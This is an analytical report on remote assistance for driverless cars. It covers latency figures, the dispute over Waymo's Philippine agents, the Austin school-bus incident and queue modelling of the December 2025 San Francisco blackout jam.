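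*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their agents intervene. The table therefore compares the companies' rules, and a company with strict rules may still depend heavily on its agents.

### Latency figures

Latency is the delay between something happening at the car and the agent seeing it, or between the agent's answer and its arrival. Five companies supplied figures, in their letters or in later correspondence with Markey's staff:

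| Company | One-way latency | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | Usual range |
| May Mobility | 500 ms | Worst case |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | Average |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | Average |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Average |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Median |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Median |
| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case |

Aurora and Tesla gave no delay figures. Tesla's omission matters most because its agents are the ones who may drive. Markey's office listed the Motional and Nuro figures among the averages. The table doesn't establish that Zoox has a slower connection than Waymo, because half of Waymo's messages take longer than its median and the company did not disclose its worst case. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual delay. If the same ratio held for Waymo's Philippine centres, some messages would take around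 a second.

### Why delay matters more to a remote driver

A remote driver sees the road late, and the resulting command then arrives late. Twice Waymo's median one-way delay gives a total of roughly 300 ms for a US centre and 500 ms for a Philippine one. Before any allowance for human reaction time, a car would travel this far in those periods:

| Speed | In 300 ms | In 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
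| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 14.5 m |

Delay impairs steering as well as braking. The driver turns the wheel, sees no effect, turns it further, and then has to correct for having turned it too far. In an early experiment, reported in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell found that people operating a mechanical hand with a delay learned to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see the result. That strategy doesn't work for a car in moving traffic, which helps explain why Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph.

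In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people driving with a delay in a simulator and found that performance was already worse at about 300 ms. Markey's February letter accurately cites the study as evidence that such a delay can reduce driving performance, but his office's March report cites it as evidence that the delay can make remote driving dangerous. The study is a good reason to be wary of remote driving at speed, but worse performance in a simulator doesn't establish how dangerous a delay is on the road. The study also didn't test remote advice, and the report acknowledges that no research or federal standard identifies a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

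If the agent takes 8 seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car behind the delivery truck waits 8.3 seconds for an answer from a US centre and 8.5 seconds for one from the Philippines. If delivery trucks stay for ten minutes on average, the chance that the truck leaves during the 8.3 seconds is about 1.4%. The extra 0.2 seconds for an answer from the Philippines raises that chance by 0.03 percentage points.

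The oncoming lane changes much faster. If a car comes along every 10 seconds on average, there is a 56% chance that at least one will appear while the agent is answering. An agent's assurance that the lane is clear would therefore be almost useless, whichever country the agent is in. The agent should judge things that change slowly, such as whether the truck is parked, and the car should check the traffic as it pulls out. Waymo similarly explains in its letter that requests to agents aren't designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

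A faster connection would therefore help only a little. Waymo could save more time by getting requests to agents sooner or making the scene easier for them to understand.

### The dispute over agents in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Senator Markey that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Markey called this "completely unacceptable". In his letter the day before, he had argued that all remote agents should work in the US. He reasoned that distance adds delay, foreign data-protection laws may be weaker, and hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". He also wanted agents to hold a driving licence, and his later report specified a US licence.

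The opposition is bipartisan. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman from Georgia, asked the Transportation Department to investigate. He wrote that overseas agents might not understand English or American road signs, and that they would not face the consequences of reckless decisions. He also asked whether foreign staff could see or hear passengers.

Waymo's main reply is that its agents advise the car, which drives itself. Agents in the Philippines must have a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and English at level B2 (roughly upper intermediate), and must take drug tests. Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars operate, and contractors manage them under Waymo's direct supervision. The US team handles the hardest cases.

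Markey is right that distance adds delay, but he overstates the problem, because the delay is too small to matter much for a stopped car waiting for advice. Waymo also overstates its case when it says that the layout of the network matters far more than miles. The Philippines are some 11,000 km from California, and light in optical fibre takes at least 55 ms to cover that distance, which is more than half of the extra 100 ms that Waymo reports. Waymo notes that its two US sites have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart, but light covers 1,000 miles of fibre in about 8 ms, so that comparison would hardly reveal an effect.

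The risk of a takeover is more serious, though Markey's phrase exaggerates it. If Waymo describes its system accurately, intruders could answer the cars' questions and propose paths, but each agent's account would give them only the functions that agent has qualified to use. The cars would still brake for obstacles they detect. However, they might accept false answers about closed lanes or dark signals, and intruders could send such answers to many cars at once. A US centre has the same weakness, although American police could reach it faster.

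A driving licence is a modest safeguard, whether it is from the US or the Philippines. Only the US test covers American rules, so much depends on the quality of Waymo's training. Carter's concern about English conflicts with Waymo's stated requirements. He cites a fatal crash in California to support his case, but it involved a truck driver at the wheel, so it is not evidence about remote advice.

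Accountability is the strongest reason to care where remote helpers are located. US investigators can question a worker in Michigan more easily than a contractor's employee in the Philippines. Miller, who considers remote assistance a sign of good design, agrees that working across borders makes oversight harder. Waymo logs every interaction and is itself subject to US law, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

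Waymo already scores every agent for correctness, so it could answer the safety question by publishing error rates for each centre. The comparison would have to cover the same types of request, because the US team receives the hardest ones and might otherwise look worse than it is.

On March 31, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices, and his office said he would soon introduce a bill covering agents' location, latency and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A House committee has already approved a location rule for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2, as part of a larger transport bill, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). That rule would change little for Aurora, the only long-haul trucking company in Markey's inquiry, because all its agents already work in the US.

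## When the remote helper is wrong

In the best-documented case of a remote agent misleading a robotaxi, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus on January 12, 2026. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so a rule requiring all agents to work in the United States would not have prevented it.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

East Oltorf Street has two lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no divider. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were strobing and it had two stop arms out on the driver's side. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes. The NTSB's preliminary report gives this sequence:

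1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars overtook the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind did the same.

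Shepardson wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so Shepardson may have inferred the cause.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. Its report omits how long the agent took, what was on the screen, whether the agent rewound the video, the software's confidence level before it sent the question, and whether the software detected the stop arms as the car drove by. In September 2026 the agency still labelled its account preliminary and had named no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

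Two federal investigations may reveal more wrong answers from remote helpers. The NTSB is also looking at a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. NHTSA's recall query is examining the violations that followed Waymo's software fix.

### Earlier mistakes

In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction against a red light. It had been waiting at the light with a passenger aboard, according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024). After starting forward, the car detected a moped coming from the left and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Nobody reported an injury. Waymo filed the report because the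 passenger thought the moped might be damaged.

The narrative in that report does not mention a remote agent. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* quotes a March 2024 Forbes article in which Waymo attributed the error to "an incorrect command from a remote operator". The two accounts are compatible, but neither explains whether the software failed to read the light or read it correctly and followed the agent's command anyway. The second possibility would be more troubling, because the car would have had the evidence it needed to reject the command.

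In May 2021, a Waymo carrying the YouTuber Joel Johnson got stuck at a row of cones in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo said afterwards that its remote staff had given the car incorrect guidance, which made it harder for it to get back on its route. The car drove off when a roadside crew came to collect it. Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, was surprised that nobody had commanded it to stay put.

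Senator Markey asked the seven companies to describe every crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance had played a part. They replied as follows:

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Named no cases and repeated that its agents only advise |
| May Mobility | Withheld the details as confidential and pointed to its federal crash reports |
| Motional | No crash or near-miss in which remote help played a part |
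| Nuro | Named no cases and reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles |
| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets |
| Waymo | Withheld the details as confidential |
| Zoox | Its federal crash reports would show any such role |

Only Motional answered directly. Crash reports are a poor substitute because the San Francisco report did not mention the remote agent and the Austin case involved no crash.

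### How an agent can get a simple question wrong

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wondered whether the Austin agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. A slow connection probably wasn't the cause. The car had already stopped for the bus, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so even images several seconds old should have shown them. The NTSB does not say what licence the agent held.

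The wording of the question is a more likely cause, because it combines two questions. An agent can answer "no" because the vehicle isn't a school bus or because its signals are off, and the software can't tell which the agent meant. An agent in a hurry may also answer a different question, such as whether the car has to wait. On a road with two lanes each way, Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus on the opposite side unless a divider separates the two directions, but California does not. An agent who helps cars in both states could see the lights flashing on East Oltorf Street and apply California's rule by mistake. Waymo says it trains its agents on local road rules, and nobody has shown that this mix-up happened.

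The agent may also have had a poor view. Three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, and each could have briefly hidden a stop arm. The cars were unlikely to hide the red lights near the roof, but a strobe is dark between flashes, so a still image can show a bus with no lights on. Watching live video for a second or two largely avoids this problem.

By the time the agent replied, four cars had driven past the bus, as drivers usually do when a bus has its signals off. As an illustration, suppose that drivers pass a bus 95% of the time when its signals are off and 20% of the time when they are on, and that the agent began 99% sure that they were on. Each pass is then 4.75 times as likely with the signals off, so an agent who counted the four passes as independent evidence would drop to about 16%. But drivers copy each other. If the last three merely followed the first, the four passes provide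 little more evidence than one, and the agent should still be about 95% sure. The car's software could also make the mistake of treating the passes as independent, and if Shepardson is right about what prompted the question, the passing cars had already lowered its confidence.

Waymo's agents do not watch a car until it requests help, so they have to understand the scene from scratch. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long this takes in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, and asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The Austin agent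 may not have needed that long, because recognising a stop arm is much easier than reconstructing a whole scene. But an agent may need longer to judge whether a queue is moving, or whether an officer has released it.

People also overlook things they rarely encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Waymo has not published what proportion of the buses its agents check have their signals off, but if nearly all do, agents may become prone to missing the few with signals on.

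Finally, agents work under time pressure, because Waymo scores them on speed as well as correctness. The threat of immediate decertification encourages care, but it may also discourage agents from reporting an error that nobody else has noticed. Aurora forbids retaliation for reporting fatigue, and it investigates how an error arose in case its tools or procedures need to change. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations and counsels the agent, with dismissal for severe or repeated problems. Those approaches seem more likely to uncover a badly worded question, because the companies don't assume that the agent was at fault.

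### What the car can refuse

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its cars would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the agent's images were out of date. Nuro said its system is designed to override inputs that could create a risk. Markey's office replied that the Austin case "casts doubt on this assurance".

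The companies' examples mostly concern objects in the car's path, which its sensors can check. The Austin agent was answering the car's question about what the bus's lights and stop arms meant, rather than suggesting a path. Those signals required the car to stay where it was, though the road past the bus may well have been clear.

In the San Francisco case, the car's traffic-rule check failed to reject a false instruction about the light, but its collision check then detected the moped and the car braked. This gave only partial protection, because the rider also had to brake, and fell.

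A car can still resist a wrong answer about a rule if its designers make it demanding enough. Let p be the car's own estimate that the bus signals are on, a the agent's accuracy, and r the number of times worse it is to pass an active bus than to wait needlessly for an inactive one. If the agent answers "no", the car should go only if

p / (1 − p) < a / ((1 − a) × r)

If an agent who is right 98% of the time answers "no" and r is 100, the car should go only if it had estimated the chance of active signals at below about 33% before asking. If r is 1,000, the limit falls to about 5%. A car whose estimate was 50% should therefore stay stopped in both cases.

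The Austin car passed the bus. Either its software had already calculated that the signals were probably off, or it gave too much weight to the agent's input, or its designers gave too little weight to the danger of passing a bus. Waymo could determine which from its logs.

Koopman uses a thought experiment to examine when a remote helper is responsible for a crash. He imagines a shuttle that steers itself along a fixed route while a driver on board works the accelerator and brake. He moves the driver to a distant office, then replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next, software takes over at every traffic light it can read, and the person presses a button only when prompted to say whether a light is red or green. Finally, the company renames the job "remote assistant" and changes nothing else. If the person presses "go" at a red light and the shuttle hits somebody, Koopman can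 find no step at which that person stopped being responsible. He thinks anyone whose advice is likely to change a car's behaviour in a way that affects safety should owe a duty of care to other road users.

Waymo maintains that the ADS makes the final decision. It could settle the dispute by publishing how often its cars refuse when an agent wrongly tells them they may go. If they refuse most of the time, the agent is one safeguard among several, but if they almost never refuse, Koopman's shuttle is a fair description. The Austin and San Francisco cases can't provide this figure, because both became public only after the car had moved.

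### Remedies and their cost in delay

A car could stay stopped until it detects for itself that the bus has folded in its stop arms, whatever an agent tells it. If pupils take 40 seconds to board, the car loses at most 40 seconds, and the drivers behind it have to stop for the bus anyway. The rule needs a time limit because a car that mistakes a parked bus for an active one could otherwise wait all day. It would also work badly at a dark signal, where the power may be off for hours. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for four years for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. With such a standard, stopping in a travel lane might no longer count as safe.

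Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a bus. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 2,500 cases. With r at 1,000, a car that had estimated a 50% chance of active signals could then accept their answer. But the agents would see the same images and read the same question. If half of their errors have shared causes, both will be wrong about once in 98 cases, and the car should accept their answer only if it had already estimated the chance of active signals at below about 9%. The second agent would be more useful if given a differently worded question or an earlier piece of video. If each agent takes 8 seconds, asking one after the other takes 16 seconds, while asking both at once takes only slightly longer than asking one. Using two agents also doubles the work for that type of request, which matters most when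 agents are already busy.

Waymo could split the Austin question in two, asking first whether the vehicle is a school bus and then whether any red light is flashing or any stop arm is out. An "I can't tell" button would let an unsure agent keep the car stopped. The screen could also replay the bus's arrival before the agent answers, to show whether its signals had come on. A 10-second clip would delay the answer by 10 seconds, or 5 at double speed. That short delay is worth it for a bus, but playing a clip at every blocked lane would add to the queues behind the cars.

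The Waymo car could have treated the agent's answer as provisional, kept checking for the stop arms as it pulled away, and stopped again before it reached the front of the bus. Its view of the stop arms probably improved as it got closer. Checking again adds almost no time when the agent is right, but it would not help if the software could not recognise the stop arms at any distance.

**Logging and audits.** Reviewing answers afterwards does not delay the car, but it cannot prevent the first mistake. May Mobility enters each agent's proposals in the vehicle's log and records agents' screens. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo reviews a sample of events. A random audit of 2% of answers has only a 2% chance of including any particular mistake, so it is likely to miss rare errors. Software could instead compare each answer with what the car recorded seconds later. In Austin,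 the car's cameras should have captured the school bus's stop arms at close range just after the agent answered "No".

**Avoiding buses.** Koopman points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or routed them away from school buses, using the bus positions in online tracking apps. Waymo also refused the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road when pupils travel. Detours would add a few minutes to some school-day trips, while suspending the service would leave riders without it for part of the morning and afternoon. Koopman wants people outside the company to have a say in that decision when the company knows its cars are breaking a traffic law. Before the NTSB published its account of the wrong answer, he roughly estimated that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither that estimate nor Waymo's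 claim that its cars do better than people separates the violations that began with a remote agent's answer from those the software committed alone.

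## The San Francisco blackout and the limits of remote capacity

A remote agent's answer can also come too late. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E) customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across a large area, and that evening many Waymo cars sat at stop lines or in the middle of intersections, waiting for an agent to reply.

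### From the substation fire to the return of service

The fullest accounts of the blackout are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions about the blackout in a filing dated January 30. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) draws on records from the city's dispatchers, fire department and transit operators. Smart Cities Dive reports PG&E's times for the outage. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reprints a San Francisco Chronicle article on the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

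| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals | Waymo |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins | Smart Cities Dive |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks | Smart Cities Dive |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
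| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation checks rise well above their usual number | Waymo |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Lurie texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire truck | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
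| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts the mayor that all the places he listed are clear | Mass Transit |

Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, except in a few areas that still had no power.

The company says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing on March 2, 2026 that problems with driverless cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts can be true, since a fleet may cross most intersections with dark signals without help while a few of its cars block streets. The situation changed sharply at about 5 p.m., just after sunset at 4:54.

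Suspending rides did not clear the streets. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Returning cars still had to cross junctions where the signals were out, and one widely shared video showed Waymo cars stuck outside the depot at 14th and Folsom Streets. This helps explain why reports to the city peaked after rides were suspended. Tow-truck operators said they were removing cars for hours before service resumed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

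### What each number counts

At a January 9 conference with the commission, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). It released its main figures three weeks later. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also reports how many cars Waymo's crews had to fetch.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
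|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed on Saturday | Waymo |
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of 120 seconds or more, in that area and period, in which a car could not proceed without outside help | Waymo |
| 62 | Cars that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved | KQED |
| 42 | Separate incidents with a known location that people reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight | SFMTA |
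| 31 | Calls from city dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, between about 3 and 8 p.m. | SFMTA |
| 53 minutes | The longest of those calls that the city describes, most of it on hold | SFMTA |

The figure of 1,593 counts events, an average of about two for each of the 829 cars. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo had in the city.

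The commission's definition also covers more than cars stuck at dead signals. Waymo says the total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. But the definition also treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, but Waymo declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

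The retrieval figures agree closely. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, and SFMTA calculated from Waymo's percentage that there could have been up to 64. The sources differ more on how often emergency crews moved a car themselves. Waymo knows of two cases, while the city's records show at least four.

The city's count of 42 incidents is certainly too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork and the count leaves out complaints without a location, but it is still seven times the six incidents of the previous Saturday. The 31 hotline calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total. The 53-minute call took up about a third of that time, and the others averaged about three and a half minutes. The hotline had also been slow during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

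### Why the cars stayed put

Since December, Waymo has blamed the jams on its cautious policy of having cars request confirmation at dark signals. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that Waymo could have avoided the jams by letting the cars proceed without this check. But the cars used the same check at 2 p.m., when most of them were handling the outage. The policy explains why a car would wait for a slow answer, but not why the answers became slow.

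Koopman thought the cars' software had worked as intended. He told Fortune the episode was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Waymo's own filing supports this view, as the company reported that response times lengthened when requests surged. Waymo was short of capacity at the peak. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the total would have been 58 hours of work, enough to occupy about 12 agents from the start of the outage until the pause.

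Nobody outside Waymo knows how many agents were working that night. The company's figure of about 70 on duty dates from February 2026 and covers its whole fleet, and SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. He was very probably right, because the distance adds only a fraction of a second to each answer.

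Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue added to the delays caused by a shortage of agents. He has seen companies in the industry struggle to sort, assign and reassign requests when there are too many. Waymo could have this problem because its agents answer only the types of request they are certified for, so some may be free while cars wait for others. Smith also wondered whether agents had offered advice that the cars rejected. Waymo has not confirmed either idea.

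Several experts told Axios that they suspected the mobile network. The blackout affected cellular service, and a car without a connection can't receive an answer. A complete loss of contact is unlikely, because Waymo saw the surge of requests arrive and nearly all the stopped cars later drove on. SFist's *Supervisor Mahmood calls for hearings into Waymo* (2025) reports Waymo's position that its cars can operate without a mobile signal, but this doesn't help a car that has stopped to wait for a reply. A weak network could still have slowed the agents down by delaying or degrading their video. Mobile masts often have backup batteries that last some hours, so service may have worsened late in the afternoon. Waymo has not published its connection logs, which would show whether the network was at fault.

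Ordinary gridlock certainly contributed. Waymo's December blog post called the failed signals the main cause of the city-wide congestion. Police were directing traffic by hand, and cuts to rail service might have put more people on the roads. But stopped robotaxis also caused congestion. In seven of the city's 42 incidents, a stationary Waymo blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, told the Associated Press that five Waymos crowded the intersection outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Smith noticed in the videos that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent's answer can't help the second car in such a line until the first one moves. SFMTA admits that it can't use its records to separate the effects of the outage from those of the cars.

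Koopman also argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The company did so almost five hours after the outage began and nearly an hour after requests surged. At the hearing, Waymo said it had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Those reasons were fair at 2 p.m., but by 3 p.m. Waymo's own facilities had lost power and city dispatchers were calling its hotline. The delay can't have caused the first stoppages, but it left many more cars on the road to join the queue.

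Mayor Lurie has said that he asked Waymo to get its cars off the road and that the company complied. His first text came nine minutes before the pause. The time of his phone call with Mawakana is not public, so the texts do not show whether he prompted the decision.

The evidence best supports the view that the jam came from cautious software combined with too few remote staff to answer requests at the peak. Neither would have caused a jam like this alone. Gridlock and the late pause in service made it worse, and the mobile network's role is unproven. A simple queue model shows how caution and limited staffing together can produce such a jam, and why it can form suddenly.

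### A queue with a limited number of cars

Suppose that N cars share c agents. Each car drives for an average time Z, then stops and sends a request. It waits for a time W until an agent is free and for a further time s while the agent deals with the request. The full cycle lasts Z + W + s, so the fleet sends N/(Z + W + s) requests a minute. If all the agents are constantly busy, they answer c/s requests a minute. In a steady state the two rates are equal:

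N/(Z + W + s) = c/s

Solving for the wait gives

W = N·s/c − Z − s

If the result is zero or negative, the agents can keep up. The formula leaves out the brief waits that may still occur when several cars request help at once. Engineers use the same model for factories where a few mechanics look after many machines.

The inputs here are illustrative. Let N be 800, c be 70 and Z be 4 minutes. The first is close to Waymo's count of 829 cars, but those cars were not all in the area at the same time. The second is the February staffing figure, which does not establish how many agents were on duty in December. The results depend heavily on how long an agent takes over each request:

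| Handling time | Wait for an agent | Cars driving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.2 minutes | 560 | 240 |
| 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 140 | 660 |

A fourfold increase in handling time makes the wait 14 times as long. If agents took only 8 seconds, no lasting queue would form, and 70 of them could serve more than 2,000 cars. Response times of a few seconds on a normal day can therefore fail to show how long waits would become if requests took longer to handle.

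The driving time between requests has a similar threshold. If each request takes 2 minutes to handle, agents keep up as long as each car drives for at least 21 minutes between requests. Early in an outage, a car may encounter only a few dark signals and request help at even fewer. As the outage spreads or night falls, cars request help more often. Once the driving time between requests drops to 4 minutes, the wait has grown from almost nothing to 17 minutes, even though no part of the system has broken down. The events of December 20 fit this pattern.

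The wait levels off once enough of the fleet is standing still, because a stopped car sends no further requests. In the 2-minute case, this happens when more than four in five cars have stopped.

Judging by Waymo's published totals, the real queue was probably smaller than this. In the 2-minute case, agents would answer 35 requests a minute, and each answer would end a stop long enough to count as a stoppage. At that rate, the fleet would reach the day's total of 1,593 stoppages in 46 minutes, but the city's calls and reports continued for hours. Fewer than 800 cars could still produce waits this long. If 200 cars shared 20 available agents, each car would wait 14 minutes and the fleet would record 10 stoppages a minute.

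A figure as low as 20 is plausible because the agents also had to help cars in other cities. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time. In the 30-second case, by contrast, the average stop would last about 1.7 minutes, including the agent's handling time. Many of these stops would be too short to appear in the commission's count, but several in a row could still slow a junction considerably.

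### Comparing the remedies

Waymo could have shortened the queue by having its cars ask less often, answering faster, putting more agents on duty or taking cars off the road. The table starts from the 2-minute case, with its wait of 17 minutes:

| Remedy | Wait if the remedy halves or doubles the input | Level at which the queue disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer checks | 12.9 minutes | One every 21 minutes of driving, instead of every 4 |
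| Faster answers | 6.4 minutes | 23 seconds, instead of 2 minutes |
| More agents | 5.4 minutes | 267, instead of 70 |
| Fewer cars | 5.4 minutes | 210, instead of 800 |

Halving the number of checks helps least, because a car in this queue spends only 4 minutes of each 23-minute cycle driving. Halving the checks doubles that driving time, which takes just 4 minutes off the wait. But an operator can remove nearly all the checks at once by using software to notify the cars that the whole area has lost power, and the queue disappears when about 81% of the checks are gone. This requires no extra staff, but it removes the human check for hidden red lights.

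Faster answers are nearly as effective as extra staff and need no hiring. A clearer question or a better video tool could save time safely, but pressuring agents to hurry could produce more wrong answers like the one about the school bus in Austin.

Waymo would need almost four times as many agents to end the queue with staff alone. It can't train and certify them in an afternoon, so it would have to keep a reserve on call or move people from other duties. Jain told the hearing that Waymo forecasts demand and can add agents to match. That works for a busy Saturday, but a forecast based on normal demand is little help in predicting how many agents Waymo will need during a substation fire.

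Taking 100 cars off the road shortens the wait by nearly 3 minutes, as long as those cars stop sending help requests. A car that parks at the nearest kerb leaves the queue immediately, while one that drives back to a depot through the dark area may need help several more times. Waymo used both approaches, and Mawakana told the mayor that pulling over might sometimes be best in the congestion. Operators have some reason to hesitate, because removing cars also takes away rides when trains have stopped running.

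In the model, a combination of smaller changes prevents a lasting queue. Having 105 agents, 500 cars and one check for every 8 minutes of driving is enough, although none of those changes would be enough alone.

Better sorting of requests, which Smith called for, does not shorten the average wait in this model, because the agents still have the same amount of work. It does let them help the most urgent cars first. An agent can free a car that is blocking a fire engine, or the front car in a line of five, before a parked one. Outside the model, this may also reduce the agents' work, because freeing one car can let others move.

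### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had installed an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, as it had promised in December. At the March hearing, Jain said that in a region-wide outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If the cars behave as Jain described, marking a region as blacked out is the most powerful of the changes, because it cuts requests by well over the 81% that clears the queue in the worked example.

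The alert will be less useful if it depends only on requests from the cars. On December 20, requests did not surge until about 5 p.m., almost four hours after the main outage began. PG&E's outage reports or the first calls from city dispatchers would have given Waymo an earlier reason to mark the region and start parking cars.

Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, given its hotline dispatchers more training and improved its staffing for major incidents. Sam Cooper, its program manager for incident response, admitted that "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. He said Waymo now makes sure a line is always open during large events. He couldn't say how many people the company had added for surges, or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area"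 notices directly into its software. Fire dispatchers had sent two such notices on December 20 about a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo then blocked one of the crews.

Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support operation was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The queue model supports her distinction, since a team large enough for every ordinary day can still be several times too small for a blackout. Without a figure for surge staffing, outsiders can't tell how much of that gap Waymo has closed.

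### Large disruptions in 2026

The obvious test of the new software would be to count how many dark signals the cars cross during another big power cut and how often they request help. No such figures appear to be public. The large disruptions that halted Waymo's San Francisco service in 2026 had other causes, so they tested its fleet management more than its handling of dark signals.

The first came on July 4, when crowds leaving a fireworks display filled the roads of the Presidio, a park at the city's northern edge, and stranded dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Sending fewer cars to the area would have helped, but marking the region as blacked out would not, because the cars were stuck in traffic. The city knew the event's date and place well in advance. Two weeks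 later Lurie asked the state for standards on how robotaxis should operate during major events and emergencies, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported.

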